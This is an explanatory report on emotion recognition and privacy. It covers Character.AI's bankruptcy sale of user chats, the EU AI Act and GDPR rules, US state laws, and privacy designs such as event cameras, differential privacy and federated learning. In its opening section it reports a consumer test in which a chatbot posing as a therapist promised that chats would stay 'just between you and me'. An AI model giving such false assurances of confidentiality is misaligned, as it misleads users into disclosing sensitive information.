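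Users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. Character.AI's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". But another clause of the policy, quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, allowed disclosure in a "sale of company assets". The company relied on its policy to argue that it could transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

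On 14 November the company named an opening bidder for the service, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. Four days later, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. A coalition of 42 attorneys general then objected that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore the privacy policy, refuse deletion requests and resell the data. The company disclosed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was backing the bidder, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

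Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) rejects calling this a sale to a data buyer. It says that chat histories will move so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will be transferred. The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and the sale is expected to close around the end of the month.

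The company has a point, because many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a new owner can't continue them without the history. But a user who accepted one company's promises now has to rely on another's. Excluding minors improves on the original plan, though it may miss children who gave a false age at sign-up. According to the statement, the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but there is no explanation of whether users could enforce that commitment.

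Deleting a conversation may not remove everything derived from it. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data. He cites two earlier cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy both improperly obtained data and the models built with it. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude sensitive conversations and the models trained on them.

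These problems don't make distress detection a mistake, because it doesn't require keeping a risk score for years or attaching it to an IP address. To offer a crisis line, a chatbot needs to process the current conversation, and earlier ones can help it detect that a user is getting worse. A company may want to keep some flagged conversations to find out why its safeguards failed, but it could do that with a small sample that it deletes soon afterward.

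Keeping more user data can also make detection less effective. A man who has read about the Character.AI sale may decide not to tell a chatbot that he is thinking of suicide, and software that relies on his words would then fail to detect the risk.

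## The European Union's rules on emotion recognition, and laws elsewhere

A product can infer emotion from a face, a voice, a pulse or a typed message, and European law treats these sources differently. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans emotion recognition in some settings and regulates it in others. These rules apply only to products that meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

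### The definition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data".

Whether a system counts as emotion recognition depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A doorbell camera isn't an emotion recognition system merely because somebody could later analyse the faces it records. Products in which emotion inference is a side feature are harder to classify. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, considers it unclear whether the Act's workplace ban covers software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer the speakers' emotions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026),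 a language-based AI companion could count as an emotion recognition system if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. The Act's examples include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and a company can't avoid the rules by saying that it detects an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions. The definition also excludes software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. It would therefore cover the "joy" measure in Affectiva's demonstration but not "brow furrow".

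Stress is hard to classify as either an emotion or a physical state. The Commission's guidance on the workplace ban suggests that the ban covers it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that, under the guidance, the ban's medical exception does not extend to monitoring stress or burnout. That limit would be unnecessary if stress were outside the ban. A smartwatch maker could still argue that its stress score describes bodily activation, which is a physical state like fatigue.

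The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". Facial expressions, voices and heart rates all qualify, so a heartbeat picked up by a radio sensor across the room would too. A program that inferred frustration from the words of a typed message, such as "this is useless", would not be using biometric data, but one that inferred it from typing rhythm probably would, because the Commission's draft treats keystroke patterns as biometric data when software uses them to guess a customer's gender.

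The EU definition excludes text, so it doesn't cover typed conversations with companion chatbots, which China's rules do cover. LG's "emotional" audiences also seem to fall outside the definition, because they are based on viewing records.

### Three sets of rules

The Act's rules on emotion recognition begin on different dates:

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
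| Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duty to inform the people exposed | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Mainly providers, with some for deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

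The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date, and delayed the duties by 16 months. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. As of October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Stakeholders including more than 110 EU-based companies had also lobbied for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules generally, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

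### The ban at work and in education

Legislators gave two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, says in its one-page guide *Forbudt brug af AI* that AI cannot reliably infer people's feelings from data. The second reason, which would remain even if better software could remove the first, is the imbalance of power, because an employee or student can hardly refuse.

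The Commission's guidelines on the ban interpret "workplace" broadly, to include recruitment and any physical or virtual place where people work. The Dutch data protection authority also counts working from home and online learning. Companies may still analyse customers' emotions, subject to the other rules, but this is awkward in a call centre, where each recording also contains an employee's voice. The guidelines say only that the company should make sure it isn't tracking employees and have sufficient safeguards. The company could separate the speakers before the analysis and discard the employee's audio.

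The medical exception covers only therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not protecting property or preventing fraud. An employer who relies on either exception can't reuse the data for another purpose, such as performance reviews.

It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is unsure whether software may legally predict from employees' faces in video meetings who is about to resign. The Dutch authority interprets the ban as covering intentions too. The Forum also criticises the lack of a clear line between emotion and mood, and points out that signs of pain or tiredness can look like signs of emotion.

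The exemption for obvious expressions is another weak point. According to The Irish Times, a WeWork executive once suggested using cameras to track moods in the company's shared offices, and a prototype gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile. In the EU, an employer couldn't use a system that labelled a smiling worker "happy". A system that only counted smiles would fall outside the definition unless a manager treated the count as a measure of happiness, so an inspector would have to check how the manager used the numbers as well as what the software did.

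Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies quoted in the same article, says that cameras that track workers' expressions could be useful if employers involve workers in the decision and never use the results for negative feedback. Employees would find it hard to check how the results were used.

### What the notice must contain

Since August 2026, deployers have had to inform everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than the first exposure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a pop-up before a computer game that captures players' emotions. They also suggest a sign at every entrance to an exhibition where a system subject to the same duty estimates visitors' ages.

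The duty also applies when the analysis happens later. A bank that records calls and scores the callers' emotions overnight, as Budapest Bank did, would have to tell callers at the start of the call.

The notice can be very short, because the AI Act doesn't require deployers to give reasons. A station operator could comply with a sign that said "Emotion recognition in operation", although commuters wouldn't know whether the purpose was safety or advertising. An employer who uses a banned system is breaking the law even if a sign discloses it.

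The duty to give notice has two gaps that affect people who didn't choose the technology. Police and other authorities don't have to give notice when the law permits them to use emotion recognition to detect, prevent or investigate crimes. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system only for personal purposes, so a man who wears glasses that estimate his dinner guests' moods has no duty under the Act to tell them.

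### The Commission's examples

The Act classes every emotion recognition system that it doesn't ban as high-risk. The Commission published its draft guidelines on this class on 19 May 2026, with examples of systems on each side of the line:

| System | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch that tells its wearer whether she is sad or bored | Yes | It infers emotions from heart rate or voice |
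| Call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction | Yes | It infers emotions from tone, pitch and volume |
| Game-testing software that measures players' excitement and frustration | Yes | It infers emotions from faces, posture and gaze |
| Police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" | Yes | It infers anger from movement and faces |
| Concert cameras that detect an aggressive mood in part of the crowd | Yes | They screen the emotions of individuals |
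| Car camera that detects a drowsy driver | No | Drowsiness is a physical state |
| Device that counts a newsreader's smiles | No | It only observes an expression |

Producing only totals, as ViaQuatro said its system did in São Paulo, doesn't take a system out of the EU's high-risk class. The concert system is high-risk even though its output describes an area of the stadium. The call-centre system is high-risk even if it is used only for statistics, and whether or not it can identify the caller.

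A car camera that detects only drowsiness is not in the high-risk class. If a carmaker added anger detection, the camera would become part of an emotion recognition system, which would put it in that class.

The smartwatch is the most debatable example, and heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* expects it to cause discussion in the wearables industry. The draft puts the watch in the same class as a police body camera, even though the wearer has chosen the watch and can ignore its readings, which someone facing an armed officer can't do with the camera's. The draft specifically says that the classification applies even if only the wearer sees the result.

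There is still a reasonable case for regulating the watch. A provider can sell a high-risk product but must assess and reduce its risks, document how the system works and state its accuracy in the instructions. An accuracy figure would have helped buyers of the watch in the Leiden study. But the Act doesn't require providers to measure accuracy against people's own reports, so a provider might test against annotators' labels and publish a much better figure.

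A watchmaker could also respond by changing the label. If "stressed" makes a watch high-risk and "low energy" describes a physical state, the company has a strong incentive to sell the same calculation as "low energy". The new label might be more accurate, but it would not improve privacy, because the watch would collect the same data.

Providers have few other ways to avoid the high-risk duties. The Act lets them exempt some systems that pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people, which emotion recognition usually does. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The original Act exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

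These examples are not final. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned, and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. Companies have had to comply with the duty to inform since August, but the Commission's guidelines on that duty refer readers to the high-risk guidelines, which are still a draft, for a detailed explanation of emotion recognition. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

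### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR fills several of these gaps. It applies to personal data of any kind, so a company that infers emotions from typed messages needs a legal basis even though the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply. It also requires the company to tell people why it is analysing their data, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. The station operator's sign would therefore satisfy the AI Act but not, by itself, the GDPR.

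People can also ask for a copy of their data, including inferences about them, and in many cases can object to the analysis or have the data erased. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of sensitive data, which include health data but not emotions. An inference that someone is depressed is therefore more likely to qualify than an inference that they are annoyed. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, which strengthens the case for protecting inferences about mental health.

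Biometric data are also on the list, but the GDPR defines them more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, they must allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and they get the extra protection only when a company processes them for that purpose. A camera that measures a smile without recognising the person might process biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the Hungarian authority treated callers' voices as ordinary personal data in the Budapest Bank case. The think tank also argues that the Commission has overlooked a recital in the AI Act, under which the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If a court agreed, many systems that can't identify anyone might fall outside the AI Act's rules.

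In a joint opinion on the proposed Act, the EU's data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, except for well-specified uses such as health. Legislators adopted that approach only for work and education.

### Enforcement so far

On 14 May 2026, the Italian data protection authority warned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, about a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams. PPC Land, a news site that covers marketing and data protection, reports that employees could choose to activate the plug-in, which then analysed the messages they typed at work and gave them stress scores. It also reports that Myndoor deleted the messages afterwards and didn't give employers individual scores.

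It did offer employers a weekly report on the workforce as a whole, provided that at least ten people were using the plug-in. Only one company had received a report, and that company couldn't identify anyone from it. The authority found too little evidence of an actual violation and imposed no fine. But it concluded that future reports would probably break the law, because some employers might be able to work out whose data the reports were based on.

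Suppose, for example, that 11 employees use the plug-in one week and their average stress score is 5.0, a total of 55. One of them then goes on holiday, and the other ten average 4.6, a total of 46. If the ten employees' scores have barely changed, an employer who knows that the absent employee uses the plug-in can estimate that person's score at about 9.

The authority relied mainly on the GDPR and on Italian employment law, which bars employers from collecting information about workers that is irrelevant to the job. It told Myndoor to make it impossible for employers to obtain the stress data, even indirectly, because a contractual promise was not enough. It also cited the AI Act's ban. This is surprising, because Myndoor analysed typed text, and the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data and so exclude text. The ban's wording doesn't include that limit, which the Commission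 derives from other parts of the Act, and the Italian authority seems to have been less concerned about it. The formal warning lists only provisions of the GDPR and the Italian data protection code, so the case doesn't settle whether the ban covers text.

Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which enforces the emotion ban there, has also begun checking companies. It announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under the AI Act for emotion recognition.

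Some companies may be taking advantage of this. In the trade-press opinion piece *EU AI Act Shock*, Scott (2026) complains that vendors still offer call centres "wellbeing" dashboards that use an emoji to show each agent's emotional state, as judged from the voice. A European employer that used one couldn't rely on the medical exception just because it was called a wellbeing tool.

### State laws in the United States

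The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and most state laws that could apply to emotion inference had a different purpose:

| Law | What it covers | Does it cover an inferred emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, plus identifying information based on them | Not the emotion itself, but possibly the face scan or voiceprint behind it |
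| Washington, My Health My Data Act (2023) | Data that reveal a consumer's physical or mental health, including inferences | Yes, if it reveals something about mental health |
| Colorado, neural-data law (2024) | Measurements of the nervous system that a company uses to identify people | Rarely |
| California, neural-data law (2024) | Measurements of the nervous system | Only if it comes from such a measurement |
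| California, Assembly Bill 1883 (2026) | AI surveillance of workers' emotions or neural data | Yes, at work |

In Illinois, a company must inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a face scan or voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Emotion software that maps points on a face measures the face's geometry, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case against Meta, that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. A company that measures a shopper's expression but can't identify her therefore has a good defence, even if it stores the label "unhappy".

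Washington's law fits emotion inference better because it expressly covers health information that a company derives from other data with an algorithm. It would cover a phone app that inferred depression from someone's sleep and movements. It also protects measurements of vital signs, such as a pulse reading from a watch. A passing mood, such as boredom during an advertisement, is less likely to count as health information. A company needs consent to collect the data unless it needs them to provide something the consumer asked for, so a company that sells a watch for tracking mood may not need separate consent. Employees can't use the law against their employers.

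Lawmakers wrote neural-data laws to address headbands and other devices that measure brain activity. According to Pluribus News, the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for California's law, reported that 29 of the 30 companies it surveyed had virtually unlimited access to customers' neural data. These laws have little effect on the products in most homes. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. A stress score from a watch that measures blood flow would therefore probably not count as neural data, though a similar score from a brain-sensing headband probably would. Other privacy rules in California may still protect the watch's score as ordinary personal information.

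California's Assembly Bill 1883 comes closest to the European ban. It prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict workers' emotional states or to collect their neural data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January.

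An earlier, broader version of the bill also restricted inferences from the way people walk. A California Assembly committee's analysis of that version described the practices it covered as invasive and "scientifically questionable". Employers and industry groups objected that the wording could cover ordinary security cameras and systems that detect tired or distracted commercial drivers (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*). Legislators narrowed the bill in response.

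The Californian law still seems stricter than the European ban in two respects. It covers tools that collect workers' communications as well as biometric data, so a program like Myndoor's that inferred emotions from chat messages would probably count. Employers may also use AI surveillance tools for safety, but the tools can't infer emotions, whereas the EU allows emotion inference for safety reasons. The law's main exemption is for work under federal rules or contracts in areas such as defence and space, and it applies only where the surveillance is reasonably necessary to comply with them. Unlike the European ban, however, the law doesn't protect students.

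The penalties are also much smaller, at up to $500 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*). If each monitored worker counted as one violation, an employer with 1,000 workers would face at most $500,000 in penalties. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, but an employment lawyer whom Rosanes quotes thinks workers might also be able to sue on the state's behalf.

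Job applicants may need separate protection. The Irish Times reports that Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to infer candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. The EU's ban covers recruitment, but California's new law is mainly about employees. Since 2020, Illinois employers that use AI to analyse video interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Applicants can refuse, but the law doesn't guarantee them another kind of interview.

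## Designs that limit what sensors reveal

A regulator can fine a company for misusing a recording, but engineers can also build a product so that the company never receives one. Suppose a woman's watch estimates her mood. She may trust the watch with her pulse but not the manufacturer, her employer or a thief who breaks into a server. Each privacy design keeps something from some of these parties and leaves other things exposed:

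| Design | What it hides | From whom | What can still come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | The recording | The company and anyone who breaks into its servers | Any label the device sends, displays or acts on |
| Keeping features, deleting recordings | The picture or sound | Anyone who gets the stored data later | Identity and other traits contained in the features |
| Event camera | Most of a face's fixed appearance | Everyone, including the camera's owner | Movement, and some identity |
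| Group-only output | Each person's emotion | Whoever reads the output | Everything in the video that goes in |
| Differential privacy | Whether one person's data contributed | Anyone who sees the result | Facts about the group |
| Federated learning | The raw data | The central server and the other participants | Whatever the model updates reveal |

### Local processing and deleted recordings

Some products process recordings on the device, so they never reach the company's staff or servers. Halo's Tone feature and the driver-warning systems in new European cars work this way.

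Local processing doesn't limit what the device infers. Prégent describes Kopernica, a platform that Neurologyca announced in 2025. The company says it can interpret a broad range of emotional and cognitive states in real time "at the edge", meaning on or near the device. A device could also delete the recording and send the company only the label "distressed, 9:14 p.m.", which may be what the device's owner wanted to keep secret.

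Some products extract features from a recording, such as the distance between the corners of the mouth, and then delete the recording. Someone who steals the features can't watch or play them back, but may still be able to identify a person from them. The phone data in the six-country mood study by Kalpande and colleagues included the latitude and longitude of each student's central position during a ten-minute window. A position recorded at three in the morning is usually the student's home, which can identify them even without a name.

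Other features identify people less obviously. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers that proposed technical fixes. Several warned that bodily signals contain patterns unique to a person. One also warned of "overlearning", in which a model trained to recognise one thing learns to recognise others. A network trained only on emotion labels might therefore produce features that also reveal age, sex or identity.

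Developers can use adversarial learning to make it harder to identify people from sensor features. They train one network to produce the features and another to identify people from them, and adjust the first until the second fails. Someone with a better network or more data might still be able to identify people.

### Cameras that record only changes

An ordinary camera records the brightness of every pixel many times a second. In an event camera, each pixel sends a report only when its brightness has changed by more than a set proportion since its last report. The report contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell. If the threshold is 20%, a pixel that goes from 100 to 125 sends one report, then nothing more while the brightness stays at 125. A still face in steady light produces almost no reports, while a spreading smile produces them along the edges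 of the lips.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-DVS*, compared how easily people can be identified from event camera data and from ordinary video. They used the two types of camera side by side to film 15 people making facial and head movements. A face recognition program identified 98.34% of faces in the ordinary video and 32.12% in the event data.

That is a large reduction, but the event data still revealed a good deal about identity, since guessing among 15 equally common people would be right only 6.7% of the time. A recogniser built for event data might do better. In a home with four residents, the program would also have far fewer people to distinguish.

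The cost in emotion accuracy is harder to pin down, because most of the emotion clips came from films and online videos, which the researchers converted into simulated event data. These are the results for some of the systems they tested on a collection with six emotions, where guessing would score about 17%:

| System | Ordinary video | Simulated event data |
|---|---|---|
| VAANet | 50.2% | 35.3% |
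| DFAN | 54.3% | 39.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 41.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' own | 59.4% | 56.4% |

All six existing systems in the comparison lost between 12 and 15 percentage points. The new system lost only three, but it also used sound and a transcript. It scored 45.3% with event data alone and about 49% with only sound and a transcript, so most of its accuracy was available without the camera. A voice can also identify a speaker, so a product that needed a microphone to reach 56.4% would bring back some of the risk that the event camera removed.

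In the recordings made with a real event camera, average accuracy on the posed movements was 38.5% with event data and 27.8% with ordinary video. The difference was only about three points in medium and bright light, but in near darkness accuracy fell to 8.9% with the ordinary camera and stayed at 37.4% with the event camera. This would help in a car at night, and it would also let a device sense people in a dark bedroom, where an ordinary camera would record very little.

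### One mood for the whole room

A teacher or concert organiser may want to know how a group feels without assessing any individual's emotions. *Variational Encoder—Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-Functional-Design (Group) Emotion Recognition* (Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué, 2026) describes a system built for this purpose. VE-MD processes the whole image, without first cropping faces or tracking people, and gives the group a single label of positive, neutral or negative.

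During training, VE-MD also learns to draw the lines of people's limbs and facial features, because how people stand and face each other is a clue to the group's mood. One version describes each person's limbs separately, while another draws all the limbs on one map without working out which belong to whom.

On GAF-3.0, a collection of group photographs, the version with the shared map was almost as accurate as the version that separates people (89.92% against 90.06%). A more private design, which learns from limbs and faces during training but draws neither when in use, scored 82.95% at best, slightly below the 83.56% of a system that never learned about limbs. On VGAF, a collection of group videos, VE-MD reached 82.25% when it also used sound.

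Augusma and colleagues state that they don't anonymise anything. Their system, VE-MD, takes in complete video frames, so an operator could save them or run face recognition on them. If only one person is in view, the group label describes that person. The researchers also tested VE-MD on datasets labelled for individuals, including one of students in online classes, where it classified a student's engagement correctly 69.0% of the time. To protect individuals, an operator would need to set a minimum group size, and people in the room would have to trust the operator to enforce it.

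### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

Even with a minimum group size, an employer may be able to estimate an absent worker's score by comparing two weekly totals, as in the example based on the Italian stress plug-in. Adding random noise to each total would make this estimate less accurate, and differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough.

Let *D* be a set of people's data and *D*′ the same set with one person added or removed. A program *M* that adds noise to its results meets the standard if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

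Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's participation can change the probability of any result. Participation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and 148 times when ε is 5.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a worker took part. After seeing a result with an ε of 1, the employer can be at most 73% sure. With an ε of 5, the limit is 99.3%, which is hardly any protection. "Differentially private" means little on a product's label unless the company also states the ε.

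A program can add random noise from the Laplace distribution to a total before publishing it. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the total, divided by ε. If stress scores run from 0 to 10 and ε is 1, the scale is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. The employer who subtracts one noisy total from another then gets an estimate of the absent worker's score with a standard deviation of 20, which is useless on a ten-point scale.

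The noise also makes the group's average less accurate. For 11 workers, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, enough to hide most real week-to-week changes. For 1,000 workers, it is about 0.014 points. Differential privacy therefore works much better for a large workforce than for a small team.

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because their epsilons add up. Weekly reports with an ε of 1 each reach a total of 52 after a year, which guarantees practically nothing. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the total for the whole year and add far more noise to each report.

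Even a small epsilon doesn't hide facts about a group. If a report shows that the night shift is miserable, a manager may conclude that a woman on that shift is miserable too, whether or not her data was included. When a company uses differential privacy to train a model, the guarantee covers the people in the training data, but the finished model can still infer the feelings of everyone who buys a watch that runs it.

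### Learning without pooling the data

In federated learning, a server sends a model to each participant. Each participant trains it on their own data and sends back the model's changed numbers, called an update. The server averages the updates and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the usual method, participants with more data count for more:

new model = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × model from participant *k*

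Here *n*ₖ is the number of examples that participant *k* holds and *n* is the total. In the six-country mood study, Britain had 18,832 of the 54,717 mood reports and India had 3,071. Britain's version of the shared part therefore got a weight of 34%, and India's got 6%.

Each participant in that study was a country, which would train on the pooled data of all its students. The design therefore protects a Danish student's data from a server abroad, but not from whoever holds the Danish data. If each phone were a participant, her data would be protected from both, but the system would have to handle phones that run out of battery or lose their connection. Kalpande and colleagues instead assumed that every participant took part in every round.

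The system's area under the curve was 0.744 overall but varied widely between countries. It ranged from about 0.78 to 0.88 in India, Mexico, Paraguay and Britain, and was lower in Denmark (about 0.65) and China (about 0.52). Conventional models trained on all the countries' data in one place mostly scored below 0.55 in the first four countries and about 0.60 in Denmark, but outperformed the system in China, with about 0.62.

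The comparison favours the federated system, which limits what the study can show about combining privacy with better accuracy. The conventional models received only the features available in every country, while the federated system also used each country's additional features. In China, where 17 features had too many gaps to use, the federated system was no more accurate than the conventional models. A conventional model with the extra features might have done just as well, so the study is better evidence for using local data than for federated learning.

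A model update can also reveal the data used to compute it. For example, a phone might train a simple model on one mood report. The model predicts mood by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results to a constant. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that feature, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone. A server that receives the update can therefore divide a weight's change by the constant's change to recover the feature. If the weight for "hours at home" changes by 3.8 and the constant by 0.2, the person was at home for 19 hours.

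Updates based on thousands of reports mix many people's data, which makes any one person's data much harder to separate out. But Kalpande and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes infer sensitive facts from updates or partly reconstruct the data. They suggest two defences that their system doesn't yet have: secure aggregation, which uses encryption to let the server see only the combined update, and differential privacy, which adds noise.

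### Hidden identity, exposed feeling

All these methods could work perfectly and still leave a person worse off. For example, a phone game could detect a player's frustration on the device, offer her an extra life for £2 when she is most frustrated, and then delete the data. The game would have used her frustration to sell her something, even though the company never learned who she was or how she felt.

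Researchers who work on privacy rarely address this problem. Of the 62 papers in the review by Chowdhary and colleagues, 39 described a system's input data as sensitive, but only six considered the nature of the inferred emotion. About a third treated privacy as data security, and 13 treated it as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

Only two of the papers describe methods for preventing software from inferring emotions. One method adds noise to speech, and the other alters pictures of faces so that software cannot detect brief expressions that people try to suppress. A smart speaker could in principle add the noise before sending a request to the cloud. This would hide emotion in the user's tone but not in their words, and audio language models rely heavily on words.

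Prégent's thesis provides a way to describe what the other 60 papers leave exposed. It defines emotional privacy as "the ability to manage how emotionally legible we are to others". People do this when they stay calm in front of a child or hide their disappointment at a present. They sometimes fail, and friends often see through them, but Prégent doesn't count these lapses as violations. The thesis distinguishes between controlling what others can read in a particular situation and keeping that control over time and in different settings. A violation occurs when technology makes a person's efforts to manage what others can read useless.

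In one case, Prégent imagines Marie, a surgeon going through a custody dispute. She arrives at work composed, as usual, but the hospital's monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues and temporarily stops her from signing orders. The harm would be the same if the hospital processed everything locally, deleted the recordings and kept no history. Her colleagues already knew who she was, and the display took away her choice to keep her private troubles out of her working life.

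An obvious objection is that people already read each other's emotions. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg makes a similar argument about security cameras. If a neighbour may watch the street from a window, he argues, critics need to explain why a camera is worse. Prégent replies that many small improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became smartphones. Someone who suspects that a colleague is upset may be wrong, can ask, and can tactfully pretend not to have noticed. A perfectly accurate, always-on monitor would remove the uncertainty about whether the colleague is upset.

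The reply is persuasive about perfectly accurate machines, but Prégent assumes from the start that what such machines do is a different practice. The thesis sets error and bias aside to isolate the harm to privacy, and according to one of its propositions, the main ethical risk lies in future accuracy. Present systems are far from that accurate. Even so, an inaccurate monitor could do Marie similar damage if her colleagues believed it, and she would then have to convince them that she didn't have the feeling it reported.

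### Which uses people accept

Surveys suggest that many people share these worries. *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports on American research into attitudes to different uses of emotion inference. The research found enough discomfort that Nazanin Andalibi, one of the researchers, called for regulation of both the technology and the data.

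Emotion AI is a particular concern at work. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, conclude that it acts as surveillance that enforces employers' expectations about the emotions workers display, such as smiling when they are sad. They list harms to workers' reputation, autonomy, relationships and mental health. On-device processing would do little to prevent these harms, because the employer would still get the result.

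Emotion AI draws objections even in health care, where it is meant to help the person sensed. *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, by Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues, analyses written answers from 395 American adults and calls the practice "potentially unjust and techno-solutionist" in its subtitle. Open-ended answers like these can show what people fear, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many would refuse the technology.

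The purpose of sensing affects how people view it. Marginalised people tend to worry more about privacy than the general population, yet they are more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care. In Britain, McStay (2020) drew on more than 100 interviews, a national survey and a workshop, and found a weak consensus on the need for privacy. This evidence does not support treating a person's agreement to one use as agreement to others.

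### Feedback that only the wearer sees

A device that serves only the person it senses is the best answer to the objection about exposed feelings. A watch could measure its wearer's pulse, analyse it on the device, show her the result when she asks and let her delete it. If nobody else learns anything, others can read her feelings no better than before, so by Prégent's definition she has lost no emotional privacy. A wrong reading also does less harm, because she can compare it with how she feels and ignore it.

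An earlier paper, *Emotion Recognition Software* (Prégent, 2022), argued that individuals should be free to access emotions, while states and companies should refrain from monitoring them. But a second imagined case in the thesis shows that ownership alone isn't enough. Alfred wears glasses and a watch to manage his stress. At dinner, the system detects his desire for a friend's spouse, and his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" where two other guests can see it.

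Better design could have prevented this. The phone could have kept the reading until Alfred opened the app at home, or offered only the stress measurements he had wanted. One driver-monitoring project in the review by Chowdhary and colleagues provided some of this protection. Its designers chose not to use facial expressions or speech, and let drivers choose which less sensitive data the car could collect. It was the only one of the 62 projects to include a study with users.

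User control has two limits that software can't easily remove. First, the case for it is strongest when sensors measure only the wearer, because glasses that analyse the faces around a table give their owner control over other people's data. Second, other people can press a wearer to share her own data. A jealous partner might demand to see the log, or an insurer might offer a discount for it. A watch that suggests a breathing exercise and saves nothing would leave her with nothing to hand over, but it also couldn't show her how her stress had changed over the past month, and she may have bought it for that purpose.
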